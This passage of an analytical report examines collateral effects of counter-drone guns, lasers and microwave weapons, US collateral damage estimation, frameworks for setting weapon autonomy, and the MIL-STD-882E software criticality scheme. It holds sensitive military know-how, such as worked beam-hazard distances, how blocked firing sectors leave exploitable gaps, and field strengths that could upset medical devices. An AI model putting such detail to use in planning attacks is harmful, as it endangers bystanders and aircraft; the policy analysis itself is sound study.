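While the laser stays locked on, the drone blocks most of the beam, but some light passes its edges or reflects off it. Light from a matt surface scatters in all directions and weakens quickly with distance. If the drone in the example scattered a tenth of the beam evenly, the reflected light would drop below the ten-second limit within about six metres, so it could not hurt anyone on the ground. A flat, mirror-like patch is more dangerous, because even if it reflected only 1% of the beam into a cone one milliradian wide, the reflection would exceed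 the same limit for more than three kilometres. Since the drone is moving, the flash would sweep past any one person very quickly, but nobody can predict where it will go.

A beam that points above the horizon may also hit a satellite. In the example, the beam would be about 150 metres wide at an altitude of 500 kilometres and would deliver under three watts per square metre, which is far weaker than sunlight and could not burn the satellite. But it might dazzle or damage the detector of an imaging satellite, because the satellite's telescope concentrates incoming light onto a few detector elements.

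### Microwave energy beyond the drone

The electric field of a microwave beam only halves each time the distance doubles, so the far edge of the danger zone is hard to define. For example, a weapon at the 100-megawatt level that GAO gives for this class, with an antenna that concentrates the power a thousandfold in one direction, would produce a field in the beam of about 1,700 volts per metre at one kilometre and 170 at ten.

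The international standard for medical equipment used at home requires testing at 10 volts per metre. With nothing in the way, the beam would exceed that level for more than 100 kilometres. An infusion pump within that distance would not necessarily fail, because the standard uses a sustained signal, and the weapon's very short pulses may have to be much stronger to disrupt a circuit. Walls and hills also block much of the energy. But a commander still needs to know what lies far behind the drone, as well as what is beside it.

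Antennas also leak energy sideways. If the power leaking in some direction is a thousandth of the power in the beam, the field there is about a thirtieth as strong as the beam's, or 55 volts per metre at one kilometre. A clinic or control tower near the weapon could therefore receive a field stronger than the test level even when the antenna points elsewhere. The base's own drones are at greater risk because they fly in the same airspace as the targets.

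Microwave weapons could also disrupt passing aircraft. According to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), jamming and other counter-drone technology can disrupt airliners' radars, communications and GPS. Jammers are an imperfect comparison because they work by drowning out signals, but microwave weapons reach the same receivers with far more power.

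Even when electronics recover from the effects of a microwave weapon, the consequences may last longer. A landing aid that fails for ten seconds may recover completely, but an aircraft in fog may have needed it during that time.

### How US forces estimate collateral damage

US forces have a standard method for estimating the harm a strike will do to bystanders. The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a later edition has replaced. It lists five questions. Has somebody positively identified the target? Is anything protected within the weapon's effects range? Would a different weapon or method avoid the damage and still do the job? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably hurt? Is that excessive for the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

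The main tool is the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon poses an unacceptable risk to bystanders. It combines the reach of the warhead's fragments or blast with the likely aiming error. That error has two parts, the miss distance that 90% of shots stay within and the equivalent figure for uncertainty about the target's location. Analysts take the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of three and four metres give a total of five. They then draw a circle of the collateral effects radius around the target and check whether anything protected lies inside it.

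They do this in up to five levels and stop as soon as the estimate is "low". At each level they accept more restrictions on the attack in exchange for a smaller radius.

| Level | What the analyst uses | Restriction if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers nearly every non-nuclear kinetic weapon in the US inventory | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The largest radius for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
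| 3 | The radius for a particular warhead, fuze and delivery method | That combination, or for guided weapons a warhead with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The distance at which blast damages nearby buildings | Usually a delayed fuze, so that the warhead bursts inside the target or underground |
| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties | The chosen weapon, sometimes only by day or only by night |

At the first three levels, "acceptable" means that a person standing unprotected in the open at the edge of the radius has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, it means less than 1% structural damage to buildings from blast. The radius therefore reflects a policy choice about risk, and some fragments will go beyond it. Outsiders can follow the method but cannot check the distances, because the Pentagon keeps the radii on a classified network.

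Level 5 estimates casualties by multiplying the affected floor area, in thousands of square feet, by the expected number of people per thousand square feet and by a casualty factor. The factor is 1 for people outdoors or in buildings close to the explosion, and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half of the radius touches. Suppose only the outer half touches an office building, and it covers 5,000 square feet of floor area. If the building holds eight people per thousand square feet by day and one at night, the estimate is ten casualties by day and, rounded up, two at night.

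The analyst compares these figures with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number in the operation's rules of engagement. With a cut-off of five, the analyst would call the attack "low" but allow it only at night. If every estimate exceeds the cut-off, the attack is "5 High" and needs the approval of the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that power. Below the cut-off, the rules of engagement determine which commander may approve it. The secretary and the president can set the thresholds, and if they have not, a regional commander may. Some attacks need higher-level approval for other reasons, such as effects that would cross a border.

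Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, so the approval rule in the 2015 text no longer exactly describes current practice. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, told the outlet that such a value forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon says that its estimation process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method. Holewinski's point seems reasonable even if the number was never very precise. The Joint Chiefs themselves warn commanders not to treat a level 5 estimate as a casualty count.

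France has a similar method. Its joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents collateral damage estimation as support for a decision rather than a restriction. The American instruction is close to that position. Commanders are told not to delay fire on a lawful target solely because of the methodology, and they keep their right of self-defence. Troops defending a base against a drone attack would usually be acting in self-defence.

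### What the method leaves out

The detailed levels cover guided weapons, unguided bombs and artillery fired at targets on the ground, but have no category for guns or missiles fired upwards at aircraft. The instruction also exempts direct-fire guns on the ground, such as tank cannon and heavy machine guns, because the danger comes from scattered rounds rather than explosions. Analysts assume that weapons work as designed, so the method would not have predicted a stray interceptor like the one that NATO suspected in Przewodów. It also does not count people who happen to be driving or walking past. The method is therefore of limited help with the base's gun or the laser.

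The 2015 instruction does not appear to cover lasers or microwave weapons. Its single radius at level 1 applies to kinetic weapons. It excludes "information-related capabilities", which it says include non-kinetic fires, and states that no joint method exists for them. It often mentions cyberspace but does not name directed energy in this context, so the exclusion of lasers and microwaves is an inference from the word "non-kinetic". Commands that use the excluded capabilities are supposed to develop their own methods and answer the same five questions. The Joint Chiefs also point out that a non-kinetic weapon can still kill.

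Software for directed energy weapons exists, but its main purpose doesn't seem to be estimating collateral damage. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2025), lists Joint Laser Weaponeering Software (JLaWS) and a microwave counterpart, JHAWKS, among tools that estimate lethal effects. Weaponeering means working out which weapon and settings will produce the desired effect on a target. For conventional weapons, an earlier DOT&E report lists a separate collateral damage tool alongside the software used to choose the weapon.

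A program that can calculate how much laser light reaches a drone's wing should also be able to calculate how much reaches a cockpit five kilometres behind it, given the drone's position and the weather. The effects of microwaves are harder to predict because they depend on the wiring of every device in the beam. Two otherwise identical radios may respond differently if one has a longer cable.

Even a good estimate of the side effects of a laser or microwave weapon is difficult to check afterwards, whereas a bomb leaves a crater and damaged houses that investigators can count. Cannin (2021), in *Directed-Energy Weapons*, praises these weapons for being silent, invisible and often hard to attribute, but the same qualities make their side effects easy to miss. Someone with a small retinal burn may not connect it with a military base, and a hospital technician who resets a frozen monitor may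 blame its software.

### Controls that replace the blast radius

The base needs to know which directions a beam makes unsafe, how far the danger extends in each, and when. A circle around the target does not show this. For moving ground targets, the Joint Chiefs already allow analysts to draw the radius around protected objects rather than the target, so that forces shoot only while the target is outside those areas. The base could do the same for wreckage from a drone by marking a strip around the village and firing before the drone enters the strip or after it leaves.

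Laser weapons are usually controlled with a blocked sector, a range of directions in which the weapon cannot fire. Westman writes that each time the operator of AeroVironment's system presses the fire button, the computer checks whether the beam points away from the keep-out zones, whether the weapon has locked onto a target, and whether the safety switches and subsystems are in order. A single failed check, or "no vote", blocks the shot. The command system, which combines radar with the signals that aircraft transmit, can also block the shot when a protected aircraft is near the beam. If a shot becomes unsafe after firing starts, the computer can cut the beam in a fraction of a second.

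These checks need no human decision, and they can only prevent or stop a shot. They are probably faster and more reliable than an operator at predicting whether an airliner will cross the beam in the next two seconds. But because they depend on the system's data, they do not protect an aircraft that is missing from the air picture or a friendly drone that is listed as hostile. In February 2026, for instance, the US military used a laser to shoot down a border agency's drone near El Paso.

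Blocked sectors also leave gaps in the defence. If the laser cannot fire along the approach path while an airliner is landing, an attacker can send a drone down that path just behind the airliner. The base then has to cover the gap with another weapon, delay the landing or accept the risk. A microwave weapon leaves larger gaps because its wider beam requires wider blocked sectors.

The US military's Laser Clearinghouse protects satellites by comparing planned laser firings with satellite orbits and working out when a beam must stay off. This works for a scheduled test, but a base defending itself against drones doesn't know in advance when or where it will shoot, so somebody has to calculate the no-fire times for whole regions of the sky and load them into the weapon beforehand. This schedule goes out of date when satellites manoeuvre.

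According to Inside Defense, a US Air Force instruction of April 2024 also sets requirements for certifying the safety of new or modified directed energy systems. Certification checks the design of the equipment and does not replace an estimate of what a particular shot will do in a particular place.

### Coordination with civil aviation

In April 2026, after watching demonstrations at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), announced that a high-energy anti-drone laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". It also signed an agreement with the Pentagon on precautions. The Associated Press reported in *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (WTOP News, 2026) that their statement did not specify the precautions, and that Democratic senators wanted detailed answers before they would accept that the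 lasers were safe.

Approval for microwave weapons has lagged behind approval for lasers. David Bagnati, who led a Pentagon task force on drones, said in August that lasers had approval for use at critical facilities and that microwave systems were "nearing similar approval", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon wants to deploy lasers, other counter drone tech in US* (2026). The delay may reflect the wider beam of microwave weapons, or the regulator may have looked at lasers first.

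On 9 November 2026, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a memorandum of understanding on testing and using counter-drone technology. Under it, the FAA will review proposed systems, assess their safety risks and check that plans to keep them clear of aircraft are adequate. It will also give the other agencies technical data on unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If it still considers the protection inadequate, it can restrict the airspace. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* adds that the departments will coordinate technical requirements and field tests, share data, and consider the rules and test results of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates civilian use of the radio spectrum.

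The power to restrict airspace protects aircraft whether or not the weapon's own safeguards work. It also shifts the burden from the military to airlines and passengers, who temporarily lose access to the airspace. The agencies have not published the memorandum, and when DefenseScoop asked for the text, the Pentagon added nothing to the press release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the FAA can veto a weapon or only close the airspace around it, or whether the review covers people and medical equipment on the ground. The published summaries are almost entirely about aviation.

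### Is directed energy really low-collateral?

Much of the support for the claim that directed energy weapons cause little collateral damage comes from people who want the weapons to succeed. Cannin, a US Air Force major, writes that they offer "a high likelihood of low collateral damage", but gives no measurements and calls for further research to quantify the effects. Cannin also expects that forces could use these weapons more routinely than any others. If they did, a small amount of harm per shot would add up.

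Westman reports that AeroVironment's team engaged over a thousand drones "without incident" in more than 66 test events over four years. If that is accurate, the true incident rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three per thousand engagements. That limit would be reassuring for a gun, but less so for a laser that fires every day near an airport. The article does not define an incident, and test ranges normally keep aircraft and bystanders away, so the record mainly shows that the equipment does not hurt its own crew.

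The FAA's assessment is the closest thing to an independent test. The regulator does not sell lasers and had closed airspace because of them two months earlier, which makes its change of mind more credible. But its finding is narrower than the general claim, covering only the risk to passenger aircraft from one laser system with its safety controls in place. It does not establish that wreckage is harmless or that the beam is safe for a glider pilot whom the radar has missed. The announcement also included no test data that outside engineers could examine. When Bagnati described the approval for microwave weapons in August, it had not yet been granted.

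The claim of low collateral effects is sound within a few hundred metres of the drone. Unlike a gun or missile, a laser has no warhead and scatters no fragments of its own. This advantage follows from physics and doesn't need a test to establish it. Further away, low collateral effects depend on the controls, which require accurate information about who else is in the beam. A commander who uses a small *s* to justify less human checking should therefore use a larger value whenever that information is incomplete.

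The extents for the laser and the microwave weapon in the table come from the worked examples above.

| Weapon | Main side effect | Extent | Reversible? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Missed rounds and fragments | Several kilometres along the line of fire | No | Blocked sectors, self-destructing shells |
| Missile | Failed interceptors, debris from both aircraft and interceptor | Up to the missile's full flight range | No | Choice of where to intercept, self-destruct |
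| High-energy laser | Eye injury, dazzled sensors | Tens of kilometres behind the drone for eyes, much less for burning | Dazzle often, retinal burns no | Keep-out zones, automatic cut-off, satellite and airspace clearance |
| High-power microwave | Upset or burnt-out electronics, including medical devices and friendly drones | No sharp edge; the field halves as distance doubles | Upset often, burnt-out chips no | Wide blocked sectors, lower power, airspace restrictions |
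| Any of the four | Falling wreckage, perhaps with a live charge | About 300 metres from a height of 300 metres at 40 metres a second, more if the drone glides | No | Choice of where the drone comes down |

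## How militaries choose the degree of autonomy for each function

The base needs more than an estimate of each weapon's side effects to decide which functions to automate. Researchers and military advisers have proposed several methods for deciding this, and navies have long had their own practice. The methods differ in how much weight they give to the harm a weapon might do.

### Four kinds of function and ten levels

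Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide work into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. At the base, detection and tracking acquire information, identification analyses it, selection is the decision and firing is the action. Assessment starts the cycle again with new information about the target. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from Marine Corps University, uses a similar military sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It predicts that automation will significantly change every step except the decision, which will still need a human "on the loop".

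Each kind of function can have its own level of autonomy on a ten-level scale. At level 1 a person does everything unaided, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all. The scale suits decisions best, while a radar's autonomy can usually be described precisely enough as "low" or "high".

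The designer gives each function a provisional level of automation and asks whether it would overload the people involved, leave them unaware of what is happening, make them complacent or let their skills decay. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be, and revises the levels if necessary.

In the earlier raid example, 20 hostile objects and two false alarms are all four kilometres away and approaching at 40 metres a second. Detection, tracking and identification can be highly automated, but the operator should see the camera picture beside the computer's label and have some grounds for disagreeing with it. Regular drills without the label would help preserve the operator's own skill.

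Selection is harder. At level 5, an operator who needs ten seconds per object can check only ten before the drones arrive. The other 12 include, on average, about 11 hostile drones and one false alarm. The weapon can fire at all 12 of these at level 6, but not at level 5.

With the invented values used earlier, leaving them alone gives a loss of 1,091. If the false alarms are hobby drones, firing gives a loss of 535 with the gun and 115 with the laser. Level 6 is then better for both weapons, because the loss from so many unanswered drones outweighs even the gun's side effects. If the false alarms are crewed aircraft, firing gives a loss of 2,662 with the gun and 2,242 with the laser, so level 5 is better for both. Changing the weapon doesn't change the decision in either case, though it could when the operator had time to check everything.

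The base could also add staff. Three operators could check all 22 objects in 80 seconds, and selection could stay at level 5. Firing can be highly automated in either case.

A designer using this method considers the operator before the weapon, and considers side effects only later, as one of the consequences of errors. The method also sets no limits on acceptable workload or the severity of errors. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

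### The case against fixed levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The Board, a committee of outside advisers to the defence secretary, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of them and found the levels "counter-productive". They drew attention to the computer and away from how it worked with its operator. They also implied that a vehicle could run at one level for a whole mission, but in practice several functions run at once, and the division of work between computer and operator changes as the mission goes on.

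The armed services turned the levels of autonomy into development plans in which each milestone was a more sophisticated machine function. According to the Defense Science Board, this produced brittle systems that needed extra people to fill the gaps. The Board also says that planners had expected to run 20 surveillance-drone patrols but came to demand 85 around the clock, and that a single combat air patrol could need 170 people.

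This criticism applies mainly to giving a whole system a single number. Parasuraman and colleagues let each function have its own level, and the Defense Science Board itself says that others had misread Sheridan's early scale, which was meant to describe how a person and a machine interact at a given moment. The base can therefore reasonably say that selection will run at level 5 tonight, but it would be a mistake to order a "level 6 laser."

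The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system from three angles instead of assigning it a level of autonomy. One is who uses the automation, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the mission commander. If each of the base's weapons selects its own targets, its operator has less to do, but the officer in charge of all three must reconcile their choices. Another is when the automation operates. Staff have time before a raid to set permitted targets and blocked sectors, and software can monitor for signs during the raid that the plan no longer fits the situation.

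The remaining angle is a set of five trade-offs that more automation can upset. The examples in the table apply them to the base.

| Trade-off | What could go wrong at the base |
|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | Software tuned to drones that fly straight at the runway fails when they follow a road |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | The computer keeps to its firing order after an airliner has changed course |
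| Central or distributed control | Two weapons that choose targets separately fire at the same drone and leave another alone |
| Local or wider view | The laser's camera shows the drone but not the helicopter behind it |
| Short-term or long-term goals | The base stops every drone but keeps civilian aircraft away for weeks |

In this framework, collateral damage is mostly a warning sign. "Avoidable collateral damage" in friendly-fire incidents is one indication that designers have divided responsibility badly. That helps investigators after an accident, but it does little to help the base choose between a laser and a gun beforehand.

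The Defense Science Board also wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy. It thought proven functions such as automatic landing were underused, and its later *Summer Study on Autonomy* called for immediate action to speed up adoption. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took the Board's 2012 advice as their starting point in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, and Bornstein (2015) repeated the recommendation to industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, on behalf of a Pentagon research group. Neither source shows that the advice changed what any weapons programme designed.

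### Damage before a human regains control

Scharre (2016) deals more directly with harm in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His method is to estimate how much damage a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. This "damage potential" depends on how dangerous the weapon is, what it attacks and where, how fast it engages, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches, and how long a person needs to notice the failure and intervene.

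A less destructive weapon has a lower damage potential, all else being equal. Scharre contrasts an autonomous weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs with one that carries a taser, and considers weapons that attack people to be more dangerous to civilians than those that attack only tanks or radars. By this reasoning, militaries could give more autonomy to a laser restricted to targeting small drones than to a gun.

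But other things are rarely equal. A laser may do less harm per engagement than a gun, but it has no magazine to run out, so a fault can make it do more harm in total. Suppose a fault makes the base's computer treat friendly drones as hostile while several dozen are in the air, and the operator needs two minutes to understand the problem and stop the weapon. A gun with 1,500 rounds that fires 150 at each target is empty after ten engagements, for a loss of 900. A laser with enough power, working at the 20 drones a minute that EOS claims for its Apollo, brings down 40, for a loss of 2,200. If the software stopped the laser after five engagements until someone confirmed that it was working correctly, the loss would be 275.

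A human check before each shot has a similar effect because it keeps one failure from leading straight to the next. Scharre compares it to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. How widely a fault can spread also matters, because identical weapons running the same software may all fail together.

The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, C-RAM, combines a human check with automatic safeguards. It finds and tracks incoming rounds by itself and creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. An operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre thinks the system could in theory complete engagements lawfully without the operator.

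C-RAM uses the land-based version of the Phalanx gun. Ships can leave the Phalanx in automatic mode, but the gun has less autonomy at an air base with friendly aircraft overhead. This may be partly because the US military designed C-RAM after Patriot batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

Scharre distinguishes three jobs a person may do in an attack: operating a weapon that cannot work without help, judging whether the attack is right, and stopping it if something goes wrong. An American F-15E crew did all three over Serbia in April 1999 while steering a bomb towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the bomb's camera picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Automation can take over the steering, but the other two jobs are much harder to automate.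 A laser operator has no comparable flight time in which to look again, and so must make almost all of the judgement before firing.

The method also covers lost communications. A remotely controlled weapon that loses contact could "fail safe" by attacking only targets that somebody had already approved, "fail dangerous" by also defending itself with limited force, or "fail deadly" by choosing new targets as well. At the base, where the operators sit close to the weapons, a cable and a physical off switch reduce the problem. The choice among these responses matters more for a laser on an uncrewed vehicle several kilometres away.

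Scharre says that the military need for an autonomous weapon must be "quite high" to justify the risk, but sets no numerical limit, partly because the probability of failure is hard to estimate. Before the Challenger accident, NASA engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle as high as one in 100, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. Damage potential is easier to estimate, because the base can count its rounds and measure how quickly its operators respond. But damage potential describes the worst case, and a commander who considered nothing else would never activate a weapon with a large magazine.

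### What counts as a human decision

Work, also writing for CNAS, is more willing to let a weapon finish an attack alone. His 2021 paper proposes seven principles for using such weapons in combat:

1. A responsible human chain of command guides and oversees every use.
2. Only people decide to start a sequence that may kill, including by activating an autonomous weapon.
3. Responsibility for using force never passes to a machine.
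4. Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon knows enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians nearby.
5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone within set limits, including limits on area and time.
6. An attack involves enough human judgement if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Further human control during the sequence is optional.
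7. Commanders act on signs that a weapon is misbehaving, and somebody investigates every unintended engagement of non-combatants.

Work defends the sixth principle with the example of an anti-tank weapon that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so keeping a person in the loop for each would take 40 operators. He also warns that a blanket requirement for supervision could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons and increase collateral damage. His objection to a universal rule is fair, but it is weaker for drones that take 100 seconds to arrive, because they leave more time for a human check.

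For the base, much depends on how narrowly the commander limits the laser's authorisation. A commander who authorises it to attack small drones in the northern sector for the next 20 minutes can largely foresee the situation in which it will be used. If the authorisation lasts all week, it may cover a medical helicopter that nobody had in mind. Devitt (2023) argues that evaluating human control has to take time into account, and that autonomous systems may be especially effective in operations that run much faster or slower than human thought. A laser on watch for a week involves both, with long quiet periods and then a few seconds of action.

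Scharre would keep a person in the loop wherever communications allow it and the delay is acceptable. He and Work agree that people remain responsible and that very fast attacks may leave no time for approval, but they disagree about the default. A commentary in War on the Rocks is closer to Work, arguing that human judgement can come during development, testing or fielding and does not have to be a final press of a button. Testing can show how often the software mistakes one type of drone for another, but it cannot reveal circumstances on the day, such as one of the base's own drones returning late.

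*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law-journal article, argues for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI and cites the view that keeping a person in the loop helps ensure that somebody is accountable. That reason would still apply if the operator made at least as many mistakes as the machine. It is weaker if the operator has two seconds per target, because the operator would then be held responsible for a decision they had no real chance to make.

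### How ships switch between modes

In naval air defence, a crew can change the degree of autonomy while a weapon is in service. The crew can run the ship's combat system in manual, semi-automatic or automatic mode. They can also enter rules, which the US Navy calls "doctrine", that tell the computer which reactions to automate. A conference briefing, NDIA (2005), describes the automation of the Aegis combat system as "tailored, managed responses" governed by doctrine.

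*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ships' combat-system manuals, shows that choosing the degree of autonomy is a routine part of operating a ship. Each manual must explain how the crew enters doctrine by hand to "adjust and select" automated reactions to different threats and surroundings. It must also describe what the system can and cannot do in each mode, separately for air defence, anti-submarine warfare, surface warfare and shore bombardment. Supervisors use this information to write the ship's doctrine. Requirements for one US short-range defence system went further by having the computer choose the weapon and the number of shots according to the rules of engagement, the ship's readiness, the environment and the ammunition on board.

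A rule of this kind, using invented values, might cover any object that approaches from the north-east, flies below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, and does not identify itself as friendly. The ship would engage such an object automatically once it came within 15 kilometres. For anything else in that sector, the computer would recommend a response and a person would decide. Near a busy air route, the crew could switch the automatic rule off or limit it to a narrower sector. One ship can therefore have several degrees of autonomy at once, depending on the threat, the direction and the type of target.

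The rule works because few harmless objects fit it. An airliner can also fly at 250 metres a second, but only at an altitude of about 10,000 metres. A missile that meets the condition would cover the last 15 kilometres in a minute at most, so waiting for approval is risky. Drones are harder to distinguish from harmless aircraft. A drone flying at 40 metres a second is about as fast as a light aircraft, and a police helicopter may fly just as low. The base could copy the ship's switches, but it would have trouble writing a rule that lets the laser fire at hostile drones and almost nothing else.

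The speed of incoming missiles, the rarity of harmless objects that behave like them, and the empty surroundings justified automatic modes on naval guns, even though the guns' side effects are not small. Phalanx scatters shells for kilometres, which is more acceptable over open sea than over a town. A laser reduces the side effects but does not change the three conditions that justified automation.

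The practice extends well beyond the United States. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Watts describes the British Phalanx guns, which rotate between ships of the Royal Navy and the Royal Fleet Auxiliary and also have an automatic mode. British military doctrine, since withdrawn, called the gun "automated". Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that can switch to a supervised automatic mode. The defences he describes protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases, attack objects but not people, and have operators close enough to disable them by hand.

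This long record does not prove that the human role was adequate. In *Meaning-less human control*, Bode and Watts examined automation in 28 air defence systems, along with several well-known failures. Bode summarises their argument as saying that decades of such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific uses of force. Prominent failures are good evidence of how supervision breaks down, but not of how often.

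### How the methods compare

| Method | Does it name collateral effects? | Does it give a threshold? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four functions and ten levels (2000) | Only within the cost of errors | No | The ten levels have strongly influenced research and design |
| Three angles (2012) | As a warning sign of poor design | No | A Pentagon research group repeated the advice in 2015 |
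| Damage potential (2016) | Yes, through the weapon, target and surroundings | No number, only a "quite high" military need | C-RAM fits the reasoning but is older than the paper |
| Seven principles (2021) | Yes, through unintended engagements and civilians nearby | No number, only a deliberate human decision | They largely describe existing US practice |
| Naval modes and doctrine | Only if the crew writes rules to limit them | Yes, in the rules that the crew enters | Navies have used automatic modes for decades |

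For the base, damage potential is the most useful measure for deciding whether to give a laser more autonomy than a gun, because it includes speed and ammunition as well as the harm from each shot. The ten-level scale is better for judging what an operator can do in the time available. Neither sets how much harm a commander should accept, so two commanders could apply the same method to the same laser and reach different answers. Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, comes closer to a common rule by linking the severity of an accident to the amount of control software has.

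Naval doctrine sets thresholds for characteristics of the target, such as a minimum speed of 250 metres a second. Nobody can infer from these how many wrong engagements the captain was prepared to accept.

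## How a safety standard links severity to software control

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to follow Military Standard 882E, to a degree that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The standard, which the department published as *System Safety* (2012), applies to all kinds of American military equipment. Under its rules for software, the harm a failure could do and the amount of control the software has together determine how much analysis and testing a programme must carry out.

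### From a hazard to an index

Engineers begin by identifying hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A laser beam that passes a drone and enters a cockpit clearly qualifies. The base's engineers should also count wrong engagements as mishaps, because the directive ties the safety work to unintended engagements. These are less obvious cases because the weapon hits exactly what the software selected.

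They then rate the severity of each possible mishap. A mishap falls into a category if it meets any one of the criteria, and there are similar criteria for environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
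| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

The criteria describe what a mishap "could result in", so engineers normally rate the worst credible outcome and deal with its probability later.

For software, users of the safety standard also rate how much control each function has, from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no safety impact). They combine this rating with severity to get the software criticality index.

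| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. It controls the equipment, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. It issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
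| 4. It informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. It has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 does not require code analysis, and index 3 requires neither code nor design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

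The standard calls control category 2 "semi-autonomous", but it uses both this term and "autonomous" differently from the directive. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, while the standard classifies software by whether anything can prevent a mishap once the software goes wrong. Suppose an operator selects a drone as the target and the computer chooses when to fire. The weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive, but its firing software is in control category 1 if nothing can stop a badly timed shot.

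The matrix above comes from the 2012 text. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is 882E Change 1. The changes Hales (2023) lists in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* mostly concern civilian harm and do not include the software tables. Hales also describes plans for a draft 882F, but it does not appear to be in force, since the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a supplement issued in May.

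Change 1 defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities". *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) also quotes a Pentagon instruction from December 2023 that omits the reference to hostilities. The difference matters at a Louisiana base in peacetime, where damage to a civilian's quadcopter would fall outside the Change 1 definition but would still count as property damage.

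### The same autonomy with different worst cases

Suppose the base's laser selects and fires at drones by itself, and no safeguard can stop a bad shot in time. One hazard is that the beam could reach an aircraft behind the drone. Permanent damage to the pilot's sight in one eye would probably make the mishap critical, and a crash that killed the pilot would make it catastrophic. In control category 1, either outcome gives index 1.

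The engineers would first check the requirements, for example whether the rule against firing near crewed aircraft also covers gliders. They would look for shared weaknesses in the architecture, such as a safety check that uses the same radar track as the targeting software. They would examine how the design handles an aircraft that disappears from the radar for two seconds, then read the code to check that it follows the design. Finally, they would test the whole function in depth.

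Suppose the same software controls a low-power beam that can dazzle a drone's camera but cannot injure an eye or bring the drone down. If the worst mishap is the loss of a $20,000 camera, the severity is negligible and the index is 4. The software is just as autonomous, but the programme only has to test its safety. If the camera cost $500,000, the severity would be marginal and the index 3.

A weapon with milder effects can therefore need less proof for the same autonomy, but only if its worst mishap is mild. A laser that can destroy drones does not qualify if it could blind a pilot, and neither does a microwave weapon that could stop a hospital's infusion pump. Falling wreckage can also kill someone, whichever weapon brings the drone down. The gun, the laser and the microwave weapon at the base would all normally have index 1 if they fired without any safeguard.

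Closing the airspace would probably not change this. Under the standard, doctrine, training and warnings cannot move a hazard to the "eliminated" level. A no-fly notice is a procedure, and a pilot may miss it. Physically limiting the laser's power or where it can point is more likely to remove the hazard.

### When a human check lowers the index

A human check can move the firing software from control category 1 to 3. The software then becomes less critical, with its index going from 1 to 2 if the worst mishap is catastrophic, from 1 to 3 if critical, and from 3 to 4 if marginal. If the worst mishap is negligible, the index is 4 with or without the check.

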